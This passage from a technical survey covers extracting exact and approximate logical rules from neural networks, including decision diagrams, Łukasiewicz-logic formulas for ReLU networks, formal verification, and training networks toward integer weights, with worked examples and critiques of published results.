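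According to Trieu and Son, the program grows in proportion to the network's size. They admit that a long program may be hard to inspect by eye, and suggest using it to find important inputs and hidden neurons. In one experiment, they counted how often each hidden neuron occurred in the program and, based on the counts, replaced a network of 128 hidden neurons with one of ten. The smaller network was 92.1% accurate and the larger one 91.9%.

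On the XOR data from the ECLAIRE experiments, the five reported networks were 95.1% to 96.3% accurate, and the extracted programs were 92.6% to 94.0% accurate. When the answer depended on three inputs instead of two, the networks' accuracy was 90.3% to 92.3%, and the programs' was only 80.7% to 83.4%. The networks in the first experiment had a single hidden layer, so it provides little evidence about whether leaving out substitution helps with deeper networks.

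Trieu and Son also define fidelity as the ratio of the program's accuracy to the network's. This ratio does not measure how often the program and network agree, because two classifiers that are each 90% accurate have a ratio of 100% but can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

### Exact rules for small ReLU networks

The method in *NN2Rules* works from the weights and needs no training data. It admits ReLU neurons, whose outputs are not limited to two values, but every input must be categorical, such as a colour or a size. Users have to sort numerical inputs into ranges first. (Hidden neurons with the logistic activation function are also allowed, but the method rounds them.)

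An example network decides whether a tomato is ripe. Let r, m and b be 1 if the tomato is red, medium and big respectively. A tomato that is not red is yellow, and one that is neither medium nor big is small. The two hidden neurons then simplify to

n₁ = max(0, 3r + m + b − 3) and n₂ = max(0, r + m + b − 1),

and the network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is at least 0. For a red tomato, both hidden neurons output m + b, which is 1 if it is medium or big and 0 if it is small. For a yellow tomato, both output 0. The network's formula is therefore "red AND (medium OR big)".

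In general, the algorithm describes each neuron by a list of conditions, each paired with the linear function the neuron computes when the condition holds. In the first layer, it finds the conditions by worst-case sums, as in a subset search. In later layers, it joins one condition from each incoming neuron with AND, takes the weighted sum of the paired linear functions, and checks where that sum is positive.

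This step could again cause a combinatorial explosion, since p incoming neurons with k conditions each allow kᵖ combinations. The algorithm avoids most of them by listing the features in every condition in a fixed order, for example colour before size. Two such conditions either contradict each other or one extends the other, so combining two lists of k conditions gives at most 2k conditions. However, the fixed order splits some simple rules, so if colour comes first, the rule "big" has to become "red and big" and "yellow and big".

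The largest network tested had hidden layers of six and three neurons. Across four data sets, the full list of rules for the positive class ranged from 182 rules for judging cars to 12,802 for predicting income. Only 553 of the income rules applied to any training example, and these alone matched the network's output on 99.2% of the test data.

The rules that apply to no training example can matter when the network makes mistakes. On the cars that the network misjudged, the full list necessarily agrees with the network every time, while the rules that apply to at least one training example agree with it only 53.8% of the time. A simple version of TREPAN agrees with it 38.5% of the time.

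### Compiling step neurons into decision diagrams

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses a different form of formula. Its networks have 0/1 inputs, real-valued weights, and threshold neurons that output 1 when the weighted sum is at least 0.

They translate each neuron into a binary decision diagram. *BDD4BNN* (2021) defines this as a diagram in which each inner node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for the value 1 and another for 0. All paths test the variables in the same order and end at a leaf labelled 0 or 1. A node that tests x stands for the formula (x AND f₁) OR (NOT x AND f₀), where f₁ and f₀ are the formulas of the two nodes it leads to. Unlike the branches of a tree, paths can meet again, so different parts of the diagram can share a subformula.

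Sharing suits neurons because two partial inputs with the same sum so far can continue from the same node. For the "at least 10 of 20" neuron, we only need to count the ones and zeros seen so far. We can stop at the tenth 1 or the eleventh 0, which leaves 10 × 11 = 110 nodes, compared with 184,756 ANDs in the shortest DNF.

For a neuron with n inputs and integer weights, the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to nW, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. With arbitrary real weights, it can grow like 2^(n/2), and compiling the neuron is NP-hard.

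Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a neuron that has weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 for A, B and C and a bias of −0.52. Its formula is

(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B),

which means "at least two of A, B and NOT C". On 0/1 inputs, this is the same function as the three-input neuron that Leandro calls un-representable. Its diagram needs only four nodes.

Connecting the neurons' diagrams gives an exact circuit for the network, but even determining whether that circuit can output 1 may be hard. Shi and colleagues therefore compile the whole circuit into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact generalisation of the binary decision diagram. A program can then count the inputs that make the network output 1 in time proportional to the diagram's size, although building the diagram can take exponential time.

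The network in their main example distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. It has a 7 × 7 grid of neurons, then a 3 × 3 grid, then one output. They trained it with smooth activations and replaced these with step functions before compiling it, so the diagram is exact for the modified network. The diagram has 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. No neuron has more than nine inputs, which keeps the translation of each neuron small.

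They derived a rule from the diagram: if three particular pixels are white, the network outputs "zero", whatever the other 253 pixels are. They then filled in the remaining pixels to make an image that looks like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. A high fidelity score on ordinary images would not have revealed this.

They also compared two networks trained to tell ones from twos, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. The smallest number of pixel changes that alters a network's answer, averaged over all possible images, is 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second.

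Extracting formulas from neurons with many inputs is much harder. Shi and colleagues took single neurons connected to all 256 pixels and rounded their weights to a fixed number of digits. Two digits were enough for 98.6% accuracy on images of zeros and ones, but with five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

### Beyond small networks

None of these methods has produced rules over the inputs of a large network. The largest networks in the experiments described here were:

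| Method | Neurons and inputs | Guarantee | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED, ECLAIRE | any activation function | none | hidden layers of 128, 64, 32, 16 and 8 |
| xDNN(ASP) | any activation function | none | one hidden layer of 128 |
| *NN2Rules* | ReLU neurons, categorical inputs | exact on every input | hidden layers of 6 and 3 |
| Shi and colleagues | step neurons, 0/1 inputs | exact on every input | grids of 7 × 7 and 3 × 3 neurons |

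*Bern2Edge* handles a larger network by first training a small "student" network to imitate it. The student's activation functions are polynomials whose shapes it learns during training, and the method uses their turning points to form the conditions in its rules. The rules therefore describe the student, which may behave differently from the original.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) fits a decision tree to the activations of one inner layer and produces rules such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the answer is 2". It doesn't translate these conditions back to the inputs, so they don't multiply with each layer. The tool can also pass a rule to Marabou, a program that tries to prove statements about neural networks.

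They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, but the rule consists of thresholds on the ten neurons of the last layer, so it explains little about how the network reached its answer. A rule for the digit 2 used a hidden layer of 32 neurons. After 20 minutes, Marabou had ruled out six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the other three. Such proofs cover only the ranges of pixel values and activations found among the training images that satisfy the rule.

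Gopinath and colleagues also applied the tool to CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 activations per image from one layer and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP correctly tells cars from trucks. The tool extracted the rules in 81 seconds, and both published example rules were always right on the training images. On the test images, the rule for correct answers had a precision of 67.0%, meaning that CLIP was right on that share of the images the rule selected. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, so predicting "correct" for every image would have given a precision of 67.1%.

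## Exact formulas for whole ReLU networks, 2024 to 2026

The exact methods described so far work only for step neurons, for small ReLU networks with categorical inputs, or for clipped-identity neurons with weights of −1, 0 or 1. In 2024, Zhang and Bölcskei published an algorithm that turns any ReLU network with integer weights and biases, of any depth, into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, as long as the network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. The formula has the same value as the network at every such input. McNaughton's theorem already guaranteed that such a formula exists, but according to Zhang and Bölcskei, earlier procedures for constructing one handled only functions of one variable.

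### From network to formula in three steps

1. **Replace ReLU by the clipped identity.** Because the inputs are bounded, the weighted sum at each neuron is bounded too, and a worst-case sum gives its largest possible value B. If B is at most 1, σ can simply take the place of ReLU. If B is larger, the algorithm uses several neurons with lower and lower biases, because max(0, t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) + …, with as many terms as B rounded up. For t = 2.4, the terms are 1, 1 and 0.4.
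2. **Translate each neuron.** The algorithm removes one unit of weight at a time. If x has a positive weight in the sum f, then σ(f) = (σ(f − x) ⊕ x) ⊗ σ(f − x + 1). If the weight is negative, the algorithm first applies σ(f) = ¬σ(1 − f), which reverses all the signs. It repeats this until only variables and constants are left.
3. **Substitute.** Starting from the inputs, it inserts the formulas of each layer into those of the next.

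To check the rule in step 2, let r = f − x. If r is at most −1, both sides are 0, and if r is at least 1, both are 1. If r is between −1 and 0, then σ(r) is 0 and the right side is x ⊗ (r + 1) = max(0, x + r). If r is between 0 and 1, then σ(r + 1) is 1 and the right side is r ⊕ x = min(1, r + x). In both of these cases, the right side equals σ(f).

For the neuron σ(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), removing x₁ leaves σ(−x₂ + x₃ − 1), which is always 0, and σ(−x₂ + x₃), which is x₃ ⊗ ¬x₂. The resulting formula is x₁ ⊗ (x₃ ⊗ ¬x₂), the same conjunction that Leandro's classification gives.

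A whole network can be almost as easy to translate. The hat function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. A ReLU network computes it as max(0, 2x) − 2·max(0, 2x − 1). Since 2x can reach 2, step 1 replaces the first neuron with σ(2x) + σ(2x − 1). The second neuron becomes σ(2x − 1) and keeps its weight of −2. The whole network is then σ(2x) − σ(2x − 1).

In step 2, σ(2x) becomes x ⊕ x, σ(2x − 1) becomes x ⊗ x, and the output neuron σ(h₁ − h₂) becomes h₁ ⊗ ¬h₂. Substitution gives

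(x ⊕ x) ⊗ ¬(x ⊗ x).

At x = 0.3 this gives 0.6 ⊗ 1 = 0.6, and at x = 0.8 it gives 1 ⊗ 0.4 = 0.4, both correct. The formula has the same shape as the one for the XOR network, with x in place of both inputs. It is a contradiction in Boolean logic, but here it is fully true at x = ½.

### Formula length

Each use of the rule in step 2 replaces a neuron with two neurons, each with one unit less total weight, and adds one variable occurrence. So if the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to m, its formula has at most 2ᵐ − 1 variable occurrences. The count is usually lower because many branches end early in a constant. The formula for the majority neuron has 5 occurrences, compared with a bound of 7, and the formula for "at least 10 of 20" has 352,715, compared with a bound of 1,048,575.

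Other methods can produce much shorter formulas than the splitting rule for some neurons. Zhang and Bölcskei cite a procedure by Aguzzoli that, for a neuron with one input of weight w, produces a formula whose length grows only like w². So a neuron may have a short formula even when the splitting rule produces a long one.

The network's architecture also affects the length of the formula. Zhang and Bölcskei apply the hat function to its own output s times, which gives a sawtooth with 2ˢ linear pieces. A deep network can compute this sawtooth by stacking s copies of the hat network. The hat formula contains x four times, so replacing every x with another hat formula quadruples the number of occurrences, and the sawtooth's formula has 4ˢ occurrences of x.

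A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same sawtooth with 2ˢ hidden neurons, each with a weight of 2ˢ. Applied to this network, the algorithm returns a formula whose length grows double-exponentially in s. The table shows the first few cases, if we always remove the first remaining variable and drop constants:

| Hats (s) | Linear pieces | Length from the deep network | Length from the shallow network |
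|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 6,865 |

The formulas in each row are equivalent. The deep network's formula is shorter because the network computes each hat from the previous one, and the substitution step follows the same pattern.

Zhang and Bölcskei also tested the algorithm on random one-variable formulas of lengths 4 to 14, with 500 formulas for each length. They converted each formula into a deep network, one connective at a time, and then extracted a formula from the network. The extracted formulas were almost exactly as long as the originals, while the two older methods and the shallow networks gave longer ones. Results were similar for deep networks with three variables. These networks already had the structure of a short formula, so the experiments show that extraction preserves such a structure but did not test whether training produces one.

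### Fractional weights

Ordinary training seldom produces integer weights, and plain Łukasiewicz logic has no exact formula even for σ(x/2). This function outputs ½ at x = 1, while every formula in the logic outputs 0 or 1 there.

Rational Łukasiewicz logic, which Amato, Di Nola and Gerla matched with rational weights, solves this problem by adding connectives that divide by a whole number. If δₙx means x/n, the neuron σ(x/2) is δ₂x. This logic covers every clipped-identity network stored on a computer, because weights stored in finitely many bits are rational.

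To extract such formulas, Zhang and Bölcskei find the least common multiple s of the denominators in a neuron's weights and bias. They then use the identity

s·σ(t) = σ(st) + σ(st − 1) + … + σ(st − (s − 1)).

Each neuron on the right has whole-number weights, so the original rule turns it into a formula. The final formula divides each of these s formulas by s and adds the results with ⊕.

This can produce a much longer formula than necessary. For σ(x/2 + y/3), s is 6, and the neurons to translate are σ(3x + 2y), σ(3x + 2y − 1) and so on down to σ(3x + 2y − 5). The last one is always 0. The other five have formulas with 5, 14, 19, 14 and 5 variable occurrences, 57 in total. But the neuron only adds x/2 and y/3, so δ₂x ⊕ δ₃y is an exact formula with two variable occurrences.

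For real weights, Di Nola, Gerla and Leuştean use a logic with a connective Δᵣ for every number r from 0 to 1, where Δᵣx is r times x. The splitting rule then works for any amount of weight up to 1, not only for whole units:

σ(f) = (σ(f − rx) ⊕ Δᵣx) ⊗ σ(f − rx + 1).

Zhang and Bölcskei's example is σ(x₁/√2 − 2x₂). If we remove the whole weight of x₁, two neurons remain. The first, σ(−2x₂), is always 0. The second, σ(1 − 2x₂), is ¬σ(2x₂), or ¬(x₂ ⊕ x₂). The formula is therefore

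Δᵣx₁ ⊗ ¬(x₂ ⊕ x₂), with r = 1/√2.

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.2, both the neuron and the formula give about 0.707 − 0.4 = 0.307. The same rule produces the short formula for σ(x/2 + y/3), because it can remove x/2 in one step.

### Why the logistic function stays out of reach

Formulas in all three logics combine sums, multiples and cut-offs, so each one computes a piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces. The logistic function S is not linear on any interval, so a logistic neuron with a nonzero weight has no exact formula in any of these logics if its inputs can take all values between 0 and 1. Adding a connective for multiplication would not help, because the pieces would still have to be polynomials, and S is not a polynomial on any interval.

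If the inputs are always 0 or 1, however, the logic with real multiples does have an exact formula. An example is the neuron from earlier, S(4x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ − 3.5), which Tsukimoto's method rounds to a Boolean function. For each of the eight combinations of inputs, we join the three matching literals with ⊗ and multiply the result by the neuron's output for that combination. For (1, 0, 0), this gives the term Δᵣ(x₁ ⊗ ¬x₂ ⊗ ¬x₃), where r ≈ 0.62 is the neuron's output. Joining the eight terms with ⊕ reproduces all eight outputs without rounding.

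Between these points the formula can be far off. When all three inputs are ½, every term is 0, but the neuron outputs 0.27. The formula is also just a table of the neuron's outputs. Each added input makes it a little more than twice as long, because the number of terms doubles and each term gets longer.

In *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification* (2026), Preto and Finger suggest approximating other kinds of networks by piecewise linear functions with rational coefficients. Continuous functions can be approximated this way to any desired accuracy, but Preto and Finger describe the approach as little explored.

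### Activations outside the range from 0 to 1

Zhang and Bölcskei's algorithm assumes that a network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. Heiman and colleagues drop this assumption and scale the values down. They choose a number k and represent a value v between −k and k by

(k + v)/(2k).

With k = 10, the value 3 becomes 0.65, −4 becomes 0.3, and 0 becomes 0.5. No single k works for all inputs, but if the inputs are bounded, we can choose k large enough that no intermediate result leaves the range.

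To add two values, we add their truth values and subtract ½. For 3 and −4 this gives 0.65 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.45, which represents −1. ReLU becomes the larger of the truth value and ½. Both operations need the constant ½, which plain Łukasiewicz logic cannot express. Heiman and colleagues prove that even x + y has no formula without it. If it had one, replacing y with ¬x, which represents −x, would give a formula whose value is always ½.

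They therefore use Rational Pavelka logic, which adds a constant for every rational number from 0 to 1. One of their theorems states that this logic has the same expressive power as ReLU networks with rational weights, apart from the scaling. The theorem is not quite right as stated, because their definition uses the same k for inputs and outputs. A formula for the neuron max(0, x/2) would then need a truth value that rises half as fast as that of x when x is positive. No formula of Rational Pavelka logic does this, because the slopes of its formulas are always whole numbers.

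The mistake arises when the proof removes fractions. It multiplies the whole expression by a whole number D, so that, for example, (5/7)(x + 3/7) becomes 5(7x + 3) with D = 49. The proof then includes D in the scale of the output but not in the scale of the inputs, which now need it too. We can repair the result by using kD for the inputs and k for the output, or by allowing multiplication by constants, as a second logic in the same paper does.

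For real weights, there is an even simpler way to handle other ranges. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, a 2026 paper by the two researchers who published the extraction algorithm, builds the scaling into the network by changing the weights and biases of the first and last layers. This is enough to bring any bounded range of inputs and outputs into the range from 0 to 1. The extracted formula then describes the rescaled network.

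### When two networks compute the same function

Very different networks can compute the same function. For example, max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) uses two hidden layers and max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) uses only one, but both equal σ(x). The main theorem of *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* is that two networks with whole-number weights compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula of one can be rewritten as the formula of the other using the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic. Similar theorems hold for rational and real weights, with extra axioms for the added connectives.

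The theorem applies to what the paper calls non-degenerate networks, which lack certain kinds of superfluous neurons. In such a network, every hidden neuron is positive for some inputs and zero for others, no two neurons in a layer compute the same function of the previous layer, and every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero outgoing weight.

Most of the axioms are familiar from Boolean logic, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x and ¬(x ⊕ y) = ¬x ⊗ ¬y. A less obvious one is

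(x ⊗ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊗ ¬x) ⊕ x,

where both sides equal the larger of x and y. The paper uses it to connect two networks that compute this maximum. One network has the formula x₂ ⊕ (x₁ ⊗ ¬x₂) and the other x₁ ⊕ ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁). Exchanging the two parts of the first formula and applying the axiom gives (x₂ ⊗ ¬x₁) ⊕ x₁. Rewriting x₂ ⊗ ¬x₁ as ¬(¬x₂ ⊕ x₁) and exchanging the parts again gives the second formula.

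The hard part of the theorem is that such a derivation always exists. This follows from Chang's completeness theorem, proved in the 1950s, which states that the axioms can turn any Łukasiewicz formula into any other with the same values. Adding the axiom x ⊕ x = x gives Boolean logic and makes more formulas equivalent. The hat formula then reduces to x ⊗ ¬x, which is 0. This matches the hat function at inputs of 0 and 1 but is wrong everywhere between them. The paper has similar axioms for inputs restricted to equally spaced values, as in fixed-point arithmetic.

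A single long formula obscures the structure of the network it came from. For example, the networks max(0, max(0, 4x − 3) + max(0, 2x − 1) − 1) and max(0, 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − 2) both compute max(0, 6x − 5). The first network has two neurons in its first hidden layer and the second has one, but both formulas consist of six copies of x joined by ⊗ and differ only in their brackets.

The 2026 paper therefore leaves out the substitution step and keeps a layered graph, in which each neuron has its own formula over the neurons of the previous layer. A second algorithm can rebuild a non-degenerate network exactly from this graph. When neurons feed into several others, the graph is much smaller than the single formula that substitution would produce. For the sawtooth, each hat needs three formulas, x ⊕ x, x ⊗ x and h₁ ⊗ ¬h₂, with six variable occurrences in total. Ten hats need 60 occurrences in the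 graph and 1,048,576 in the single formula.

To apply an axiom that involves several layers, we may have to merge them first. In the example with the maximum, we substitute the hidden neurons' formulas into the output neuron, apply the axioms there, and then split the result into two layers again. Before the split, the graph has a node that computes the maximum of x₁ and x₂, which no single clipped-identity neuron can do, so the intermediate graphs of a derivation do not always correspond to networks.

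The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but gives no practical way to find one. For Boolean formulas, we can expand both sides into the row-by-row DNF and compare them. No similar set of rewriting rules is known for Łukasiewicz logic. We could try all derivations in turn until the second formula appears, but there would quickly be too many to check.

### Proving properties of a network

Preto and Finger use formulas to check what a network can do. Their networks have ReLU neurons in the hidden layers, clipped-identity neurons in the output layer, and rational weights. They use plain Łukasiewicz logic and attach side conditions to the formula instead of adding connectives for division.

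For example, let Z be a new variable with the condition that Z ↔ ¬Z is fully true, where a ↔ b has the value 1 − |a − b|. Then Z must equal 1 − Z, so it is ½. We can use Z to represent σ(x/2) by another new variable h. The condition x ↔ (h ⊕ h) makes min(1, 2h) equal to x, and the condition h ⇒ Z keeps h at or below ½. Together they force h to be x/2, so the formula for the neuron is h. This is consistent with the earlier result that σ(x/2) has no plain formula, because h represents σ(x/2) only when these conditions hold.

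With such a representation, a question about the network becomes a question about formulas. Preto and Finger treat two kinds:

- **Reachability.** Can the output ever be at least some value c? This is the case if some assignment of truth values satisfies all the conditions and also makes "c ⇒ output" fully true.
- **Robustness.** If the output is at least c, does it stay at or above ½ when each input changes by at most p? To check this, they write down two copies of the network, one for the original inputs and one for the changed inputs, and ask whether the conditions imply that the second output is at least ½.

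These encodings are described only in general terms, without a case study, but the hat function and the sawtooth can serve as examples. The hat function can reach 1, because its formula is fully true at x = ½. A test with only 0 and 1 as inputs would have missed this. The hat function is also robust for c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, because its slope is never steeper than 2, so an output of 0.9 can fall by at most 0.2, to 0.7. The sawtooth with three hats is not robust for the same values, because it outputs 1 at x = 0.125 but only 0.2 at x = 0.225.

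Unlike a fidelity score, the robustness test covers all inputs, but it can require a lot of computation. Deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can be fully true is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is always fully true is co-NP-complete. Wurm showed that checking a rule directly against a ReLU network is also co-NP-complete, so translating the network into logic does not avoid the difficulty.

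The translation itself can also be too large. Preto and Finger first list all the linear pieces of the network's function and the regions where they apply, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They plan to replace this step with a polynomial-time translation that follows the network's structure.

### Does the formula only rename the network?

The neuron σ(0.6x + 0.3y) has the formula Δᵣx ⊕ Δₛy, with r = 0.6 and s = 0.3. The formula combines the same two numbers in the same way, so one could object that it only rewrites the network in another notation and explains nothing. The 2026 theorem on rebuilding networks supports this objection, because if we can recover every weight from the layered graph, the graph cannot be a summary.

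On readability, the objection seems right to me only in the strict sense that no information is lost. In practice, that alone makes a graph with thousands of constants as hard to read as the weights.

 Heiman and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether fuzzy logic is easy for people to process.

The reply is that a formula comes with rules for calculating with it, which a list of weights does not. One network in the 2026 paper has the formula

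(x ⊗ y) ⊕ ((¬x ⊗ y) ⊗ (x ⊗ ¬y)).

Its second part belongs to a neuron that receives ¬x ⊗ y and x ⊗ ¬y. Each of these can take any value from 0 to 1, so if we treated them as independent, we would conclude that the neuron can become active. But we can reorder the second part as (x ⊗ ¬x) ⊗ (y ⊗ ¬y), which is always 0. We can therefore delete this branch, which reduces the whole network to the single neuron x ⊗ y.

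Formulas can also show whether two networks compute the same function. Networks with formulas A and B do so exactly when A ↔ B is always fully true. A solver for Łukasiewicz logic can check this without finding a derivation, although the check may take exponential time.

None of this strictly requires a formula. Marabou works directly from the weights, and an engineer could find the inactive branch by other means. The logic adds a guarantee that its axioms are complete, so every correct simplification can be derived from them.

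The objection is much weaker for networks with small whole-number weights, whose formulas contain no numerical constants. The function computed by the original hat network is hard to see from its weights (2, 2, 1 and −2) and bias (−1), but its formula, (x ⊕ x) ⊗ ¬(x ⊗ x), is recognizable as the XOR formula with x in place of both variables.

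## Training networks whose neurons are connectives, 2022 to 2026

Some methods restrict a network during training so that its neurons end up as connectives, or close to it, instead of working with whatever weights ordinary training produces. Leandro tried this in 2009 by pulling weights towards whole numbers, and revised the method in September 2026. Since 2022, other researchers have built networks directly from two-input logic gates, mainly because such networks run very fast.

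### Three ways to reach whole-number weights

Leandro first repairs the training step from 2009, whose updates could become enormous when all weights were close to zero. The new step changes the weights w to

w − [JᵀJ + μI]⁻¹Jᵀe,

where I is the identity matrix. The old step had μ·diag(JᵀJ) in place of μI. The difference is easiest to see with one weight and one training example. If the error changes by s per unit of weight, the old step moves the weight by 1/(s(1 + μ)) times the error, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. The new step moves it by s/(s² + μ) times the error, which shrinks to 0. With s = μ = 0.01, these factors are 99 and 0.99.

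The corrected step may still produce weights far from whole numbers, so Leandro tests two other methods that always end with weights of −1, 0 or 1.

Straight-through estimation keeps a rounded copy of each stored weight. The network computes with the copy, which is 1 if the stored weight is above ⅓, −1 if it is below −⅓, and 0 otherwise. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its true slope is almost always zero and would leave the weights unchanged. The method instead calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the copy and applies the resulting change to the stored weight. If the stored weight rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the copy changes from 0 to 1.

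Proximal regularization instead adds two penalties to the mean squared error:

λₛ·Σ|w| + λₐ·Σw²(1 − w²).

The first penalty pulls every weight towards 0. The second is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and highest at about ±0.71, so it pushes weights away from the values in between. Training minimises only the error for the first 65% of its steps and then phases in the penalties. The second penalty keeps falling beyond 1 (at 1.2 it is −0.63), so only the clipping at the end of training stops a weight from settling above 1. Leandro describes this penalty as a well around each whole number, but that is true only at 0.

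In the last 15% of training, the smoothing function from 2009 also acts on the weights, with its exponent n rising from 2 to 16. A higher n raises the turning point, so the function approaches rounding down as n grows, although Leandro writes that it approaches ordinary rounding. Applying it once each with n = 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no training in between, raises a weight of 0.8 to 0.99 but lowers 0.7 to 0.14.

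This could be a serious problem in straight-through estimation. A stored weight of 0.4 counts as 1 during training, but the smoothing pushes it towards 0, and the published pseudocode ends by rounding stored weights to the nearest whole number. The final network would then lack a connection that it had used throughout training.

According to Leandro, networks from these two methods generally still need the splitting rule, because a neuron's bias may not match a connective even when its weights are whole numbers.

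### Residual blocks

A residual connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. It makes deep networks easier to train, and Leandro uses it to obtain neurons that are connectives by design. If h is the list of inputs to a block and F is the inner layer, the block's j-th output is

σ(F(h)ⱼ + hⱼ + bⱼ).

The neuron that merges the two paths has two inputs, each with weight 1. With bias −1 it computes F(h)ⱼ ⊗ hⱼ, and with bias 0 it computes F(h)ⱼ ⊕ hⱼ. Any other whole-number bias makes it constant. Leandro states this as a theorem and acknowledges that it follows directly from the earlier classification of neurons.

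The theorem does not cover the inner layer. A neuron there may match no connective, and if its weights remain fractional, it may have no formula in plain Łukasiewicz logic. We would then know that the block joins two operands with ⊕ but be unable to write a formula for one of them.

The inner layer's output also has to lie between 0 and 1. The definition assumes this, but describes F as a linear layer, which doesn't clip its output. Suppose the inner layer computes x₂ − x₁, the other path carries x₃, and the bias is 0. The block then computes σ(x₂ − x₁ + x₃), the same three-input neuron that Leandro calls un-representable. If we clip the inner sum first, the merge is a connective, but the block computes a different function, x₃ ⊕ (¬x₁ ⊗ x₂).

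Residual blocks seem to help training. On heart disease data, nine of ten runs with them reached whole-number weights, compared with none of ten runs without them.

### Results on six data sets

Leandro ran each method ten times on six data sets. The table gives the mean test accuracy and its standard deviation, in percent. "LM" stands for the corrected Levenberg-Marquardt step with residual blocks.

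| Data | LM | Straight-through | Proximal | LM runs reaching whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 66.8 ± 2.8 | 66.5 ± 4.0 | 66.0 ± 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Heart disease | 57.0 ± 13.5 | 60.7 ± 10.1 | 60.0 ± 0 | 9 of 10 |
| MONKS 1 | 56.5 ± 21.8 | 60.0 ± 12.5 | 55.8 ± 12.5 | 7 of 10 |
| MONKS 2 | 63.1 ± 24.3 | 70.4 ± 7.0 | 67.1 ± 0 | 7 of 10 |
| MONKS 3 | 71.4 ± 21.2 | 63.2 ± 16.1 | 47.2 ± 0 | 10 of 10 |
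| Breast cancer | 63.2 ± 0 | 57.2 ± 12.0 | 63.2 ± 0 | 0 of 10 |

The other two methods reached whole numbers in every run. The LM figure for breast cancer comes from networks before rounding, so no formula corresponds to it.

Proximal training scores have no spread on five data sets because every run produced a network that gives the same answer for every input. Leandro explains that the first penalty removes useful weights before the second can hold any of them at ±1. On these sets, the proximal column therefore shows the score of a constant answer, a useful baseline. For MONKS 3, the networks gave the rarer answer; the more common one would have scored 52.8%. Straight-through estimation and LM each beat the better constant answer by more than four points only on MONKS 1 and MONKS 3.

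The mushroom result is especially weak, given that a rule with two conditions classifies 99.4% of the real mushrooms correctly. This data set has 12,374 examples, 4,250 more than the number of real mushrooms. If the extra examples are artificial "poisonous" ones like those of 2009, always answering "poisonous" would be right 66.0% of the time, the same score as proximal training.

Leandro credits straight-through estimation with the best overall accuracy, but the averages over the six data sets are 63.0% for both it and LM.

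All three methods also had trouble recovering known formulas. LM found an exact solution in one run out of ten for x₁ ⊗ (x₃ ⇒ x₆) and in five out of ten for (x₄ ⇒ x₆) ⊗ (x₆ ⇒ x₂). For the second formula, all ten proximal runs gave a network that always outputs 0.

### The clause missing from the MONKS formula

The best formula came from an LM run on the third MONKS problem, which reached whole numbers after six steps:

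¬(body shape ⊕ jacket colour).

The two variables must stand for "the body is octagonal" and "the jacket is blue", since the examples describe robots. The formula classifies 97.2% of the test set correctly, and Leandro attributes the errors on the remaining 2.8% to wrong labels, because the problem includes 5% noise.

The documentation of the problem rules this out. Thrun, Bala and colleagues (1991), in *The MONK's Problems*, give the correct rule as

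(green jacket AND sword) OR (NOT blue jacket AND NOT octagonal body).

The extracted formula contains only the second half, so it misses robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body. These robots can have any of three head shapes, with or without a smile and with or without a tie, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 of them among the 432 robots. This is 2.8% of the test set, which contains every robot once with its correct label. The noise affects only the 122 training examples, as OpenML, a public collection of data sets, also states.

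Noise in the training data could still have made the missing clause harder to learn, but not impossible, since AQ14-NT, one of the programs Thrun and colleagues compared, recovered the complete rule from the same 122 examples. Another, AQ17-FCLS, found only the same half of the rule as Leandro's network and also scored 97.2%. The small number of relevant examples may matter more than the noise. A third program's rule for octagonal robots with a sword and a green or blue jacket covered only three training examples.

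The residual block adds nothing to this formula. Both of its paths compute the same disjunction, y, and the merging neuron computes y ⊗ y. This equals y when y is 0 or 1, but it equals 0 when y is ½. The published formula is therefore exact for real robots, whose inputs are all 0 or 1, but wrong for some inputs between 0 and 1.

### The heart-disease formula

Leandro writes that the MONKS formula was the only one in all the experiments that needed no approximation. Judging by the printed weights, a formula for heart disease from proximal training also qualifies, since all its neurons are conjunctions. Its inputs, all scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are resting blood pressure (t), a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise (o), the number of narrowed major vessels (v), maximum heart rate (r), and whether the patient falls in the "asymptomatic" category of chest pain (c). The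 formula is

¬(¬t ⊗ ¬o ⊗ ¬v) ⊗ ¬(r ⊗ ¬v ⊗ ¬c).

In simplified form, the first bracket is max(0, 1 − t − o − v) and the second is max(0, r − v − c). Both measure signs of good health. The output is 1 minus their sum, or 0 if the sum exceeds 1. An output above 0.5 means disease. For a patient with t = 0.27, r = 0.79 and zeros elsewhere, the brackets are 0.73 and 0.79, so the output is 0.

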